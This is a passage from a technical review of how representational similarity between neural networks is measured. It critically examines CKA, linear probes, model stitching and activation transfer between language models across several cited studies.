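- *Similar geometry*: both models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
- *Shared information*: a simple probe can read the same property from both.
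- *Shared use*: the later layers of both models rely on that property in the same way to produce their outputs.

Two image classifiers can have identical activations at one layer but use them differently. Suppose that layer has one neuron for shape and one for colour, and the later layers of the first classifier use only shape while those of the second use only colour. CKA between the two layers is 1, and probes can decode both properties from either model. If every triangle in the test set is red and every square is blue, the classifiers also give the same answers. They disagree only on inputs that break this pattern, such as a red square. Conversely, two networks that compute the same function can have a CKA near zero.

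| Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Similar geometry | CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap, the cost of a transport plan |
| Shared information | Linear probes, regression, reconstruction of held-out activations |
| Shared use | Removing information from a model or swapping it between models; inputs on which two cues conflict |

### Similarity and agreement on reasoning problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They averaged the scores over all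 91 pairs of models.

| Comparison | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the dividing point | 0.274 |
| Hard problems (0 to 4 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 models correct) | 0.830 |
| Problems on which the pair gives the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which the pair gives different answers | 0.951 |
| Both models correct | 0.897 |
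| Both models wrong | 0.959 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a question in similar ways but diverge when they turn it into an answer. To explain the higher similarity on hard problems, they propose that attention spreads thinly over a prompt when a model has nothing useful to focus on, so every model averages the same text. In six models, the spread of attention (its entropy) correlated at −0.41 to −0.48 with the number of models that solved the problem. But maximum entropy grows with prompt length, and their formula does not adjust for this, so the correlation may only reflect hard problems having longer prompts.

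Usama and Chang used plain CKA, which gives inflated scores when there are few inputs. With 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 on either set, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. Usama and Chang say that centring the activations reduces this concern, but centring is already part of CKA. Their second safeguard, nearest-neighbour overlap, is better. Its chance level is below 0.03, and it was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), so the two sets of problems do differ in some way. Oddly, the paper gives these same two values for both five and ten neighbours.

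The mix of subjects may explain part of the difference. Within single subjects, the gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for commonsense and −0.122 for mathematics. The average is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the subjects are pooled. If the hard set contains a more varied mix, every model will separate its problems by subject and format, which raises CKA even if the models are no more alike within each subject. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because it has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They present this as a post hoc explanation that needs its own test.

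Sample size is less of a problem for the comparison by answers. Based on the published number of models that solved each problem, an average pair was right together on about 242 problems and wrong together on about 230. These numbers are too similar to explain the difference between scores of 0.897 and 0.959, although a different mix of subjects still could. The result counts against the idea that models look similar because they give the same answers.

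The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the most striking result, but also the least secure. Usama and Chang also report CKA of 0.944 at middle layers and 0.917 at deep layers, and they do not reconcile these figures with 0.274. Hu and colleagues, using debiased CKA and different inputs, found that CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models almost to the last layer. Even if the drop is real, it could have several causes. The last layers prepare the next token, so two models that have reached the same answer may differ there because they begin to write it differently. A single large direction could also lower CKA without any change in how the models reason.

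Untrained versions of the models scored 0.864 on the full set of problems, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes the models less similar. Having too few inputs can't fully explain the high untrained score, because nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435, with 0.006 expected by chance). The prompts are a likely source of the similarity, because problems from one benchmark share wording and format, and wide random layers tend to preserve similarity between their inputs. If so, the untrained score mainly reflects the prompts and doesn't measure how much of the trained models' similarity comes from architecture.

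They also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, which they attribute to different vocabularies. At that layer, the activations for the last token depend only on that token. If all prompts end with the same token, every row is identical and centring turns them all into zeros, leaving nothing to compare.

Usama and Chang also intervened on the models in two ways. Switching off single attention heads changed up to 63 percent of the answers a model had got right, though they note that this shows only that a head matters in general. The other intervention targeted information that the models share. A probe that predicts correctness in one model predicted it in another with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relies on changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent in a larger test on easy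 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model can answer a question without representing how easy it is. Removing a signal of easiness should change few answers, even in two models that reason identically. A better test would remove information that the answer depends on, such as a quantity in a mathematics problem, and check whether both models then make the same error. The paper also doesn't explain how a probe fitted to one model's neurons can work on a model with a different number of neurons.

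Other behavioural results are mixed. Potter and colleagues had language models play games against each other. Representational similarity predicted how the models interacted in two games, one about contributing to a public good and one about dividing a dollar, even after accounting for how much the two models' choices differed. In a third game, only the difference in choices predicted the outcome. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that, among six-word sentences, language models agree most on predictable ones, though the partial correlation was weak (0.19). This fits poorly with greater similarity on hard problems, but a predictable sentence is not the same as an easy problem.

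### Connecting half of one network to half of another

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter freezes the first layers of one network (the sender) and the last layers of another (the receiver), then trains a simple connector between them, usually a linear map plus a constant shift. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error.

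Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it as an alternative to CKA and found penalties close to zero at every layer between image classifiers trained from different random starts. Usama and Chang cite this paper as showing that stitching fails at late layers, which does not describe its main result. The first half of a network trained only to separate animals from objects also worked well in a network that distinguishes ten classes. An untrained sender gave a high penalty, particularly at late layers, so the connector was not just learning the task itself.

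Stitching and CKA sometimes gave conflicting results. For a supervised network and one trained mainly without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percent. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which CKA cannot do because it is symmetric. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when Bansal and colleagues replaced its first layers with those of a network trained on 25,000.

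Researchers took low stitching penalties as evidence that good networks learn similar internal representations. But stitching also worked between layers that should not correspond. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy when a late layer of one network feeds a much earlier layer of another, so low penalties are a poor guide to which layers match.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raised a more serious objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour, then trained a connector to map each of the ten colours to one of the ten digits. The stitched network was 100 percent accurate, although the patches contained no digits. Stitching also succeeded without a network supplying the activations, when they drew ten random points in activation space, scattered noise around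 each and treated the resulting clusters as ten classes.

The table gives some of their results on harder tasks as percentage accuracy. The stylised photographs have altered textures, so the class can be recognised only by shape.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | Birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
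| Clustered noise | Photographs | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Stylised photographs | Photographs | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. If the centres of ten clusters in the sender are linearly independent, as ten random points in a wide layer almost always are, some linear map sends each centre to a point that the receiver assigns to the correct label. Inputs near a centre then land near the right point, whatever the clusters came from. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise around the centres. The stylised photographs probably failed because the sender was not accurate enough to separate them well.

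*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways to train the connector that feeds one model's activations into the later layers of another, the receiver. *Task loss matching* trains the connector so that the receiver gives the right final answers, even if the connector's output differs from the receiver's own activations. *Direct matching* instead trains the connector to reproduce those activations. It is stricter, but it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore.

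Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose checking whether the two networks also ignore the same features. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original. They then train the connector on these synthetic images, with the receiver's response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the sender uses only colour, a synthetic image can have the right colours but no recognisable digit. A receiver that uses shape will respond to that image quite differently from the original, so the connector learns the wrong mapping and the similarity score falls.

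Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this largely corrects the misleading successes. They also find less similarity between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes to images than earlier stitching studies found. However, synthetic images of this kind look unlike anything in the training data, so two networks that respond to ordinary photographs in the same way may still respond differently to them.

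Stitching also runs in only one direction. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that the connector can give the receiver information from activity that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour. Grant's alternative learns a rotation for each network that puts the activity affecting behaviour in one set of dimensions and the rest in another. The experimenter then swaps only the first set between networks, in both directions.

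For example, Grant trained small networks to read some number of items and then produce the same number of responses. If one network has read seven items and another three, and the activity swapped between them carries the count, the first should now give three responses and the second seven. This tests whether the networks share the use of that activity, at least for the count. All the networks solved their tasks almost perfectly, but recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on which counting task they had learned. Training the rotations to make swaps succeed could itself produce some successes, so only swaps held out from training count as evidence.

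### Injecting one language model's activations into another

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried a similar transfer between language models from different developers. The study used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which read text from left to right, and FLAN-T5-base, which has an encoder that reads in both directions. The connector was a multilayer perceptron, a small non-linear network, fitted between middle layers.

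The first test passed a source model's activations for a question through the connector and found the closest match among the target's activations for 20 held-out questions. The second injected the connector's output into the target as it completed the prompt "Answer:", then checked whether the generated text was closest to the right question. The control repeated this with the activations for a wrong question.

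| Source and target | Correct question retrieved | Injection, right question | Injection, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 5 percent in either test. Retrieval worked for three of the four pairs and injection for one of the three tested.

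Even the one success was partial. After receiving the activations for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about bicycle wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. The outputs reflected something of the subject without answering the question. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activation pattern transferred and had an effect, not that meaning was shared.

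The statistics are also fragile. The 23.3 percent is 7 successes in 30 trials (corrected p = 0.047), but those trials are ten questions repeated three times each. If the successes came from only three questions, a test that counted each question once would give p = 0.25.

The failures in Mistral are hard to interpret because the study didn't test injecting a target model's own activations for the same questions. If those had no effect either, the problem would be the injection method rather than the connector. Zhou and colleagues did include this comparison when they moved country names from an English model into a German one.

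No similarity measure reliably predicted success. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three left-to-right models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5, so it separated the pairs where retrieval worked from the one where it failed. Nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate them, since its ranges were 0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40. Neither measure's range distinguishes the pair in which injection worked, and nor does retrieval accuracy, which was slightly higher for one of the pairs in which injection failed. Injection worked in one of three pairs, so a measure would rank that pair first a third of the time by chance. The study could therefore hardly have identified a good predictor.

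For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, Cárdenas Piepereit also computed the measures on untrained models.

| Models | Nearest-neighbour overlap | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Untrained | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.95 |

The untrained models look far more alike than the trained ones by both CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations that dominate both measures in trained models. The CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs, which was at most 48 (24 pairs of concepts). With 48 inputs, unrelated layers as wide as these models' (896 and 768 neurons) would score about 0.95 if the variance were spread evenly, but only about 0.02 (1/47) if one direction held nearly all the variance in each layer. The untrained and trained CKA scores could therefore both reflect chance rather than similarity.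 Debiased CKA would help to settle this.

Nearest-neighbour overlap rose with training here but fell in Usama and Chang's study, possibly because the inputs differed. Usama and Chang used long prompts with similar wording and format, and untrained networks preserve those similarities. The concept pairs used here were chosen to have little wording in common.

### What success through a simple map establishes

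The best defence of similarity measures is that some transfers between models do work. A random linear map between two unrelated models would not match sentences to their translations, so if a simple map works on new inputs, the models must share some structure. This argument is strongest when the map is a rotation, such as the one Zhou and colleagues fitted between models of different languages, because a rotation preserves distances and so can't create a resemblance. It is weaker for the non-linear connector between Qwen2 and Phi-3, which could reshape the activations as well as rotate them.

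The stitching counterexamples don't refute this reply. Colour patches and digits do share a structure, ten well-separated groups, and the connector needs nothing more. A successful map therefore establishes more when it has to preserve more distinctions. With ten classes, it only has to line up ten points, which is possible using the labels alone. Matching thousands of different sentences requires far more agreement between the representations, because a map fitted on some of the sentences can't match the rest by memorising labels.

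*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) adds theoretical support by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. High alignment can thus guarantee some transfer, but the guarantee can't be strong for every task. For example, the invented layers X and Y have a CKA of 0.99, yet no linear connector can recover a text's form from Y.

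Yamins and Nayebi offer an argument that also covers how networks use their representations. They start from the principle that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. They prove that in networks without spare neurons, a linear relation at the last layer extends back to every earlier layer, which means the two networks carry out the same computation in different coordinates. Large models, however, may well have spare neurons. The stitching results don't contradict the theorem, because recognising ten colours is far too easy a task for it to apply.

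But the theorem's linear relations hold only over the inputs that define the task. If those inputs include only red triangles and blue squares, shape and colour are the same function of the input, so no map or score computed on them can reveal which one a network uses. Testing a connector on inputs like those used to fit it can't reveal this either. An experimenter could instead fit the connector on red triangles and blue squares, then test it on red squares. The stitched network should give the receiver's usual answer if both networks use shape, but will probably call the red square a triangle if the sender uses colour.
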